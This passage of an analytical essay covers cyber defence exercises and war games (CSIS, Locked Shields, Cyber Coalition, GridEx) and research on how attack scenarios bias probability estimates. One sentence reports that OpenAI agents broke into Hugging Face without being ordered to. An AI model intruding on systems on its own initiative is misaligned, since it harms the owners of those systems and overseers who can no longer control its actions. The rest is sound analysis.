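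CSIS concludes that an adaptive attacker moves towards whatever the defender leaves exposed. If the attacker chooses second, as the agent seems to have done, the rules make that outcome almost inevitable whatever the lawmakers did. In an invented version with ten targets and 20 tokens a side, a defender who puts two tokens on every target loses four of them, because the attacker can put five tokens on each of those four. A defender who puts ten tokens on each of two targets loses six of the other eight. Real attackers can also probe defences before choosing a target, so letting the attacker choose second isn't unrealistic.

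CSIS also says the game demonstrated how well an agent can mimic Beijing. One game can't establish that, because nobody knows what Beijing would have done in the same position. CSIS, which designs such games, recommends that Congress fund more of them.

One lesson Representative Michael McCaul drew from the war game was that Taiwan is ill-prepared for a cyber conflict, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). But the players were defending American transport networks, so the game didn't test Taiwan's defences. Outsiders know little about the discussion. The organisers asked reporters to leave before play began so that participants could speak candidly, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026).

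### Defending live systems

Live exercises test whether a team can isolate a power station without stopping the generators, whereas in a tabletop exercise a minister can isolate it just by saying so.

NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE) holds the Locked Shields exercise every year. In April 2026, it brought together more than 4,000 people from 41 countries. Sixteen teams spent two days defending a fictional ally's infrastructure against about 8,000 attacks, according to CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). The teams also had to deal with international law, public communication and national decisions.

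For the power station, the SANS Institute, a training organisation, prepared nearly 70 physical industrial devices, including controllers, and connected them to 100 virtual machines. According to Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise*, participants would see turbines slow down and circuit breakers open because of their decisions. Defenders could therefore cut the power by mistake while fighting off an attacker. None of the laboratory tests of AI attackers by AISI or Booz Allen put that kind of pressure on a defending team.

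Cyber Coalition, another NATO exercise, is mostly collaborative, unlike Locked Shields, which is a competition. The Irish Times (2026) reported that about 1,800 people from 29 NATO members and five partner countries took part in 2026. They spent seven days defending digital versions of their own countries. One of Ireland's two teams lost its virtual power grid for 10 or 15 minutes, and the other kept its grid running throughout. An Irish officer said the country came out "in very good shape".

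That result is encouraging but may not be typical of Irish infrastructure. Ireland chose to defend its energy sector because the electricity company ESB had sent an unusually large team. The defenders also knew which week the attacks would come, whereas a real attack could come without warning on a Sunday night, when a utility may have one tired engineer on duty.

A lead planner told the newspaper that Cyber Coalition doesn't use AI, so its results are weak evidence of how defenders would cope with AI-enabled attackers. Other exercises have started to use AI. At Locked Shields 2026, AI tools helped attackers find weaknesses and defenders spot unusual activity, according to an Estonian report, am.ee's *Algas maailma suurim kübermäng Locked Shields, kus kaalul on riikide ellujäämine* (2026). *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) describes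 the use of AI agents in an exercise for offensive teams.

Measuring uplift requires a comparison group, which Locked Shields could provide. Organisers could randomly choose eight of the 16 teams to face AI-assisted attackers and compare how long each half kept the power on.

### What the results can support

Exercises are good at finding gaps in authority, information and timing. A single session can establish a gap if the participants hold the real jobs. If a utility's manager and engineer each think the other has to order the shutdown, their plan has a gap, however unlikely the attack is. A session that goes well is weaker evidence that the plan works, because a different attack might have exposed a problem.

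Live drills show how long a response takes more accurately than tabletop exercises do. In a hypothetical example, a water utility's manager says at a tabletop exercise that crews could have every pump under manual control within two hours. A drill takes six, because two of the people who knew how have retired. If the city's stored water lasts four hours, the taps would run dry before the crews finished.

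On the evidence ladder, a tabletop exercise is closest to expert judgement, and a live exercise is closest to a realistic test. Neither provides evidence about how likely an attack is, because the organisers script the attack. Defense One notes that American intelligence agencies had assessed earlier in 2026 that China wasn't planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, the year the CSIS scenario begins. Nothing that happened in the game is a reason to revise that assessment, though the crisis may still be worth rehearsing.

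Exercises also cannot establish how officials would act when lives and careers are at stake. RAND's players discussed options as extreme as electromagnetic pulse weapons, but suggesting them in a two-hour meeting had no real consequences. In a real crisis, officials might be more cautious, or more reckless after several nights without sleep.

The samples are also effectively smaller than the number of players, because people in the same room influence each other. RAND's 50 American players amount to four observations, and the 45 to 60 European officials amount to three. Even if the four groups were a random sample, an issue that only 47% of such groups would raise has about a 5% chance of coming up in all four (0.47⁴). Differences between the runs could have come from the players or from RAND's changes to the script, and no one can tell which.

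Organisers can also write their conclusions into the script without meaning to deceive anyone. An organiser of Cyber Coalition 2025 said its storylines were designed so that no country could win without communicating with others, according to The Watch. A Polish participant in the 2026 exercise told The Irish Times that nobody could solve every problem alone. If the organisers kept the same design, the script guaranteed that result. Such an exercise is good training in cooperation, but it isn't evidence that cooperation would decide a real conflict.

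### Whether anyone checks later

Organisers usually make recommendations after an exercise, but they seldom publish evidence of whether they worked. GridEx, a North American exercise for the electricity industry, does better than most. It takes place every two years and combines live play with a tabletop exercise for executives. More than 370 organisations took part in November 2025, according to the trade association APPA (2025). ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* reports that one of the resulting recommendations was for military bases and power companies to build a shared understanding of the electricity that important defence sites need.

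Months after the 2023 exercise, executives met again to agree on the recommendations, and several companies had already begun to carry some out, according to Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk*. SecurityWeek (2025) reported that in 2025 the organisers pointed to a 70% rise in participation by small and medium-sized utilities, which earlier reports had recommended. But higher participation doesn't show whether those utilities could now restore power faster.

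Researchers have rarely collected such evidence either. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues examined 140 papers and reviewed 14 in detail for *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (2024). Most of the exercises followed a fixed sequence of events, and most didn't systematically record what trainees learned. One reason may be the work involved, since instructors traditionally ran exercises on paper and assessed them by hand (*Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, 2026).

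The closest study of a real emergency comes from medicine. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, surveyed and interviewed healthcare staff to find out how earlier exercises had affected the response to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. They describe the existing evidence of such effects as limited. Surveys and interviews can show whether staff think the exercises helped, but not how the staff would have performed without them.

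Organisations can use exercises to measure improvement without waiting for a disaster. In *Improving Mass Casualty Event Response*, independent evaluators established a baseline by assessing a full exercise at an Israeli hospital before its staff began a new training programme. A water utility could similarly time its switch to manual pumping, fix what went wrong and repeat the drill without warning six months later.

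RAND plans a similar step for its tabletop exercises. In future runs of Robot Insurgency, players may be able to identify the attacker quickly or may start with better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the first four could show whether investing in faster attribution or better protection changes what officials recommend, but RAND would need many more groups to separate that effect from differences between players.

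## Whether scenarios improve or distort judgement

Exercises and written scenarios get people to picture an attack in detail. Planners hope this helps them notice dangers they would otherwise miss. Psychologists have found that picturing an event can also make it seem more likely than it is, which matters a lot when the true yearly chance may be 1% or less.

### A longer story can seem more likely

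A chain of events can't be more likely than any single event in it. Whenever attackers steal a password and stop a city's pumps, they have stopped the pumps, so stopping the pumps must be at least as likely as doing both. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge the chain to be more likely.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested for the conjunction fallacy at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of their 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The geometric mean of their estimates was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. Their mean was 0.47%, more than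 three times as high, although an invasion was only one way relations could have broken down.

A defender of scenarios could reply that the scenario gave the second group a useful reminder, since forecasters who hadn't thought of Poland may have rated a breakdown too low. The experiment can't rule this out, because no forecaster saw both versions. Neither event happened in 1983, but that is very weak evidence for whether 0.14% or 0.47% was the better estimate.

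The reminder explanation works less well when the same people answer both questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had suffered a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had suffered a heart attack. Sixty-five percent gave a higher figure for the second group, which is part of the first.

Adding a motive has a similar effect. In another experiment, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude by how likely it seemed. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above the option that he was a drug addict. When the option was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. The motive made the accusation more convincing, even though it ruled out killings for any other reason.

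The motives and explanations that scenario writers include let others examine a scenario, but they also make it more persuasive while making it less likely.

Suppose a planner at the water utility reads a scenario in which attackers trick an employee, move from the office network into the control system and stop the pumps until the taps run dry. The planner finds it believable and puts the chance of it happening next year at 3%. A colleague who hasn't read the scenario puts the chance that any cyberattack makes the taps run dry at 1%. The utility can't plan with both numbers, because the colleague's 1% covers all such attacks, including the one in the scenario. Estimating the chance of each step, even with invented numbers, shows how far off the 3% could be.

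| Step | Chance, if the previous step succeeds | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers get into the office network | 30% | 30% |
| They reach the control system | 20% | 6% |
| They stop the pumps until the taps run dry | 10% | 0.6% |

On these figures, the planner's estimate is five times too high. If the loss would be $50 million, an estimate of 3% justifies spending up to $1.5 million a year to prevent the attack, and 0.6% justifies up to $300,000. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that such an error can arise because people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened, and that higher number pulls up their estimate of both happening. The planner may have started from the 10% in the last row and not lowered it enough.

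If the scenario also specifies that the attackers work for a hostile state, and states carry out a quarter of such attacks, the chance falls to 0.15%. The scenario will probably seem more plausible, though, because the attackers now have a motive.

The colleague's 1% may also be wrong, because attackers could instead come in through a supplier's remote connection or a controller exposed to the internet. If each of those routes also has a 0.6% chance of success, and all three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1.8%. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios bias judgement towards outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps and against outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. A utility with one vivid scenario can therefore overestimate the risk from that route and still underestimate the total risk.

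### Imagining an outcome and listing its parts

Imagining an event can make people think it more likely, even if they don't explain why it would happen. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In the second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, though the two groups' predictions of the team's record didn't differ. Students who also had to explain the imagined event gave much the same answers as those who only imagined it.

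An essay that opens with failing ventilators and grounded planes might therefore raise readers' estimates before it offers any evidence. But Carter and Ford both had a real chance of winning, and imagining a 1% event may not raise people's estimates by the same amount.

Listing the ways an event could happen also tends to make it seem more likely. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with support theory. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that each description has some amount of support in the person's mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is *s*(A) ÷ (*s*(A) + *s*(B)), where *s* is the support. Splitting A into named parts, called unpacking, tends to increase its support because it brings forgotten possibilities to mind and makes the others more vivid. In one of their studies, people estimated on average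 that natural causes account for 58% of deaths, while separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

An analyst might give "a cyberattack stops the pumps" a support of 1 and "no attack stops the pumps" a support of 99, which makes the probability of a successful attack 1%. If the analyst then names three routes and gives each a support of 1, the estimate rises to 3 ÷ 102, or 2.9%, although the analyst has learned nothing new about the attackers. Whether 2.9% is a worse estimate than 1% depends on whether the analyst had forgotten real routes or was only responding to a longer list.

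The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenarios on experts whose forecasts he could later score. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's 2005 book, describes an exercise about whether Canada would break up over Quebec. Experts first answered that simple question, and their probabilities added up to 1.0, as they should. They then judged many detailed branches, which combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony, and their probabilities added up to 1.58 on average.

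The effect was largest in the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and change their minds fairly readily. Their probabilities added up to 2.09. Foxes normally forecast better than hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, but after the exercise the foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level, even though they had adjusted their probabilities to add up to one. The exercise changed the hedgehogs' estimates less. Tetlock and Lebow (2017), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, similarly found that experts with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to reject claims that history had nearly turned out differently.

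Scenarios therefore seem to have the most influence on the people whose judgement was already best. This should concern anyone who runs scenario workshops with open-minded analysts, but Quebec was a noisy test. Its voters rejected independence in 1995 by about one percentage point, so experts who had raised the probability of a break-up may not have been as wrong as their scores implied. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) makes the same point about a general who estimates a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses. The general may have misjudged the odds or been unlucky.

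### Evidence that scenarios help

Scenarios are popular, but little experimental evidence supports them. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) searched for experiments on whether scenarios affect managers' judgement and found three, all with students.

The two studies that measured confidence disagree. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker had MBA students forecast quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share, and give a range around each forecast. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges. Since people's ranges are usually too narrow, that was probably an improvement. But Schoemaker had no control group, so the students may have widened their ranges just because they had spent longer on the question.

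Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek did use a control group in 1996. They asked psychology students to forecast matters such as world population and Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead. Students who read one or more scenarios became more confident than those who read none. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that familiarity might explain the difference between the two studies' results, since the MBA students had chosen issues they knew. If so, Kuhn and Sniezek's result is more relevant to catastrophic attacks, because nobody has experienced one.

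The third experiment is more encouraging. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, which is the tendency to choose differently when someone describes the same outcomes as gains rather than losses. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves, and people who have just completed an elaborate procedure may feel that they decided well even if they did not.

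Phadnis and colleagues then ran three one-day workshops with working experts who were advising American transport agencies on investments for the next 30 years. The experts, who included company executives and government planners, gave their recommendations a few days before their workshop. The organisers assigned each expert to one scenario by stratified random sampling. Each group discussed its scenario in the morning and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. In the afternoon, everyone heard the results from all the scenarios.

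At the second workshop, held at a seaport, the experts changed 71% of their judgements after the morning session. When a group had found investments useful in its scenario, 63% of the changed judgements about them became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. When a group had found investments wasteful, 69% of the changed judgements about them became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. The experts' advice on real ports and railways therefore depended partly on which scenario they drew. Some of the shift may come from the group discussion and vote rather than the scenario, but a water utility that studies a single sabotage scenario should expect a similar effect.

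The afternoon sessions barely changed the experts' average confidence, which was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after it, although most individual judgements changed. The experts' preferences shifted towards more flexible plans. At the third workshop, the share of recommendations for the least flexible option, a commitment to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%, while support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%.

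Preferring flexible plans makes sense when nobody can predict the danger well. Staff who can run pumps by hand help against many more kinds of attack than a filter that blocks one known program. But the workshops had no control group, and the 351 before-and-after comparisons in the third came from only 27 experts, who each judged 13 types of infrastructure, so they are weaker evidence than 351 independent judgements would be. Flexible plans also cost more in some cases, and nobody has checked whether these plans turned out better.

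Evidence from companies is weaker still. One study that Phadnis and colleagues cite found that firms using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable, but successful firms may have more money to spend on planning.

Results about distortion probably carry over to rare attacks better than results about benefits do. The Istanbul forecasters were professionals who put the chance of an unprecedented crisis at well under 1%, a task very close to that of analysts of catastrophic attacks. However, Tversky and Kahneman designed their questions to produce errors, so their results show that the error occurs in such judgements but not how often. The studies of benefits mostly concern markets and freight, where nobody is trying to defeat the plan, and they measured confidence, preferences or satisfaction rather than whether people became more accurate.

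### The dispute over cyber-doom

Critics accused officials of using frightening stories in place of evidence long before today's AI models. In 2011 the communication scholar Sean Lawson compared what he called "cyber-doom" scenarios, in which an attack on computers brings down a whole society, with past blackouts, natural disasters and the bombing of cities in the Second World War. In those events people rarely panicked, and they repaired or worked around the damage faster than planners expected. He concluded that the scenarios were unrealistic and could push governments towards military responses that did more harm than good.

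Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins, of George Mason University's Mercatus Center, made a complementary argument the same year, comparing warnings about cyberwar to the claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. In both cases, officials asserted a grave threat and kept the evidence secret, and journalists repeated the claims. Companies that sold security to the government also stood to gain. Brito and Watkins wanted officials to release verifiable evidence before Congress regulated or spent heavily.

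The opposing view draws on the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, which listed government failures of imagination first, before those of policy, capabilities and management. On this view, demanding evidence of an attack that has never happened leaves a country open to surprise, which is an older form of the evidence dilemma.

Before 2001, some officials had imagined terrorists using a hijacked plane as a weapon. According to the 9/11 Commission, the government hadn't followed this up with the methods it had developed after Pearl Harbor, which were to think through how a surprise attack might happen, identify its telltale signs, collect intelligence on those signs, and build defences against the most dangerous possibilities. A scenario is only the first of these steps, so writing more scenarios would not have fixed the other three.

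If Lawson, Brito and Watkins are right, warnings of collapse should keep failing to come true, and actual attacks should cause containable damage. If the main danger is instead a lack of imagination, the worst attacks should take forms that planners hadn't prepared for.

Events since 2011 fit the first prediction well on the size of attacks. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes cyber operations as universally feared but disappointing in practice. Russia's cyberattacks on Ukrainian communications and energy at the start of the 2022 invasion were limited in scale, and Ukraine recovered quickly. One reason, which the paper takes from the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, is that an attacker who gains speed, intensity or control usually loses some of the others.

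The second prediction is more accurate about the form attacks take. NotPetya entered many companies through Ukrainian tax software and accidentally halted shipping terminals around the world, which looked very little like the usual stories of blackouts and plane crashes. No one ordered the OpenAI agents to break into Hugging Face. Neither event brought down a society, but a planner prepared only for deliberate attacks on the power grid would have been unprepared for both.

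This record doesn't settle the dispute. If a $100 billion attack had a 5% chance of happening each year, there would still have been a 46% chance of seeing none from 2011 to 2025 (0.95¹⁵). Lawson's historical comparisons are mostly with disasters in which outside help was still available, so they are better evidence for his claim that people rarely panic than for any claim about 100 million people losing power for a week. People who believe the warnings can also say that the warnings led to better defences, which may be true, but the same argument could excuse any failed prediction.

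Bahrami and colleagues think AI will end the pattern, because the old limits came from how quickly people could choose targets and write exploits. They could be right, but several of them work for Cisco or Dreadnode, which sell or build AI security tools. They also write that the remaining question is how fast cyberattacks gain strategic weight, but they give no date by which their prediction could be proved wrong. In this, they resemble the earlier warnings that Brito and Watkins criticised. However, Brito and Watkins's demand for public evidence is easier to meet now than in 2011, because outsiders can read the results of AISI's tests, whereas they could not inspect the secret intelligence behind the earlier warnings.

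Friedman describes a similar but wider disagreement. Some scholars think national security officials are too sure of themselves, while others think their professional culture discourages analytic risks and makes them too cautious. A rule that halved every official's estimated probability of a catastrophe would help if the first group were right but do harm if the second were. Safeguards therefore have to guard against both overconfidence and excessive caution.

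### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Most advice on using scenarios safely is plausible, but hardly any of it has been tested directly with attack scenarios. The evidence below comes from related problems.

Asking people for estimates before they read the narrative lets an organisation measure how much it changes their judgements. If a panel's median estimate of the chance of a regional blackout rises from 1% to 4% after a vivid briefing with no new facts, the organiser has reason to ask why. The workshops by Phadnis and colleagues show that this measurement is practical. It is less clear whether making an early estimate also reduces the story's influence. At the seaport, experts who had been completely certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgements after one scenario, about half the overall rate. Making an early estimate might leave people similarly reluctant to change their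 judgements, even when they should.

**Competing scenarios, including failed attacks,** have somewhat better support. *Known Unknowns* (2015), a paper on what makes people confident, cites a 1980 experiment in which prompting people to consider the alternative reduced overconfidence. For the water utility, the alternatives might be that the attackers never get past the office network, or that the staff switch to manual pumping in time. These scenarios need as much detail as the successful attack, because a one-line alternative won't counter a three-page account of disaster.

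Tetlock's result is a reason not to write too many scenarios, at least if each one gets its own probability. Suppose an expert first gives a 10% chance that an attack stops the pumps. The expert then gives three detailed attack scenarios 8% each and "no successful attack" 90%, which adds up to 114%.

Checking that the probabilities add up to one exposes this error but doesn't fully correct it. If the analyst scales everything down in proportion, the chance of a successful attack becomes 24 ÷ 114, or 21%, which is still twice the original estimate. If the analyst also splits "no successful attack" into three detailed stories and the expert gives each 40%, the rescaled chance is 24 ÷ 144, or 17%. That is closer to 10% because detail has now raised the estimates on both sides. The expert may have had a good reason to move above 10%, but rescaling can't reveal it, so it's better to go back and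 ask the expert.

Asking people how likely each possible outcome is can also make them more overconfident. Hu and Simmons (2022) found that it usually did so in ten studies in which people predicted sports results or other participants' preferences. They had expected it to reduce overconfidence, as earlier research suggested.

Training looks more promising. *Better forecasting* describes a tournament in which forecasters received less than an hour of instruction a year. Some learned a scenario method that included making the probabilities of all options add up to 100%, exploring assumptions, and considering best and worst cases. Collins calls the programme a rare case in which training people to overcome their biases improved their judgement. The forecasters learned these habits together, so it is unclear how much each one contributed.

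The same goes for **labelling every assumption**, which has the least evidence of its own. The case for it is mostly practical, as the false alarm over the Illinois water pump showed. Labels also let an analyst put a number on each assumption, and the evidence for doing that is much stronger. Tversky and Kahneman reworded their heart-attack question several ways and counted how many students still gave the narrower group the higher figure.

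| Version of the question | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| Percentages of the men surveyed | 65% |
| Percentages, after first estimating how many men are over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, after first estimating how many are over 55 | 11% |

An analyst can word questions about attacks in the same way. Out of 1,000 utilities like this one, how many will have an intruder in the office network next year? In how many of those will the intruder reach the control system, and in how many of those will the taps run dry? With the earlier figures, the answers are 300, 60 and 6, and after seeing them it is hard to estimate that 30 utilities will lose their water this way. These questions leave out routes that nobody listed, so the analyst should also ask how many of the 1,000 would lose their water to a cyberattack of any kind.

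**Having an outsider attack the scenario** is a form of the devil's advocate method, which *Known Unknowns* also lists as a way to reduce overconfidence. The outsider's instructions need to address both errors. Someone told only to find weak steps will push the estimate down, but the estimate should go up if the scenario's author has missed an easier route. At the water utility, one reviewer could look for reasons the attack would fail while another looks for a simpler way to stop the pumps. Neither should work for a company that sells the defence.
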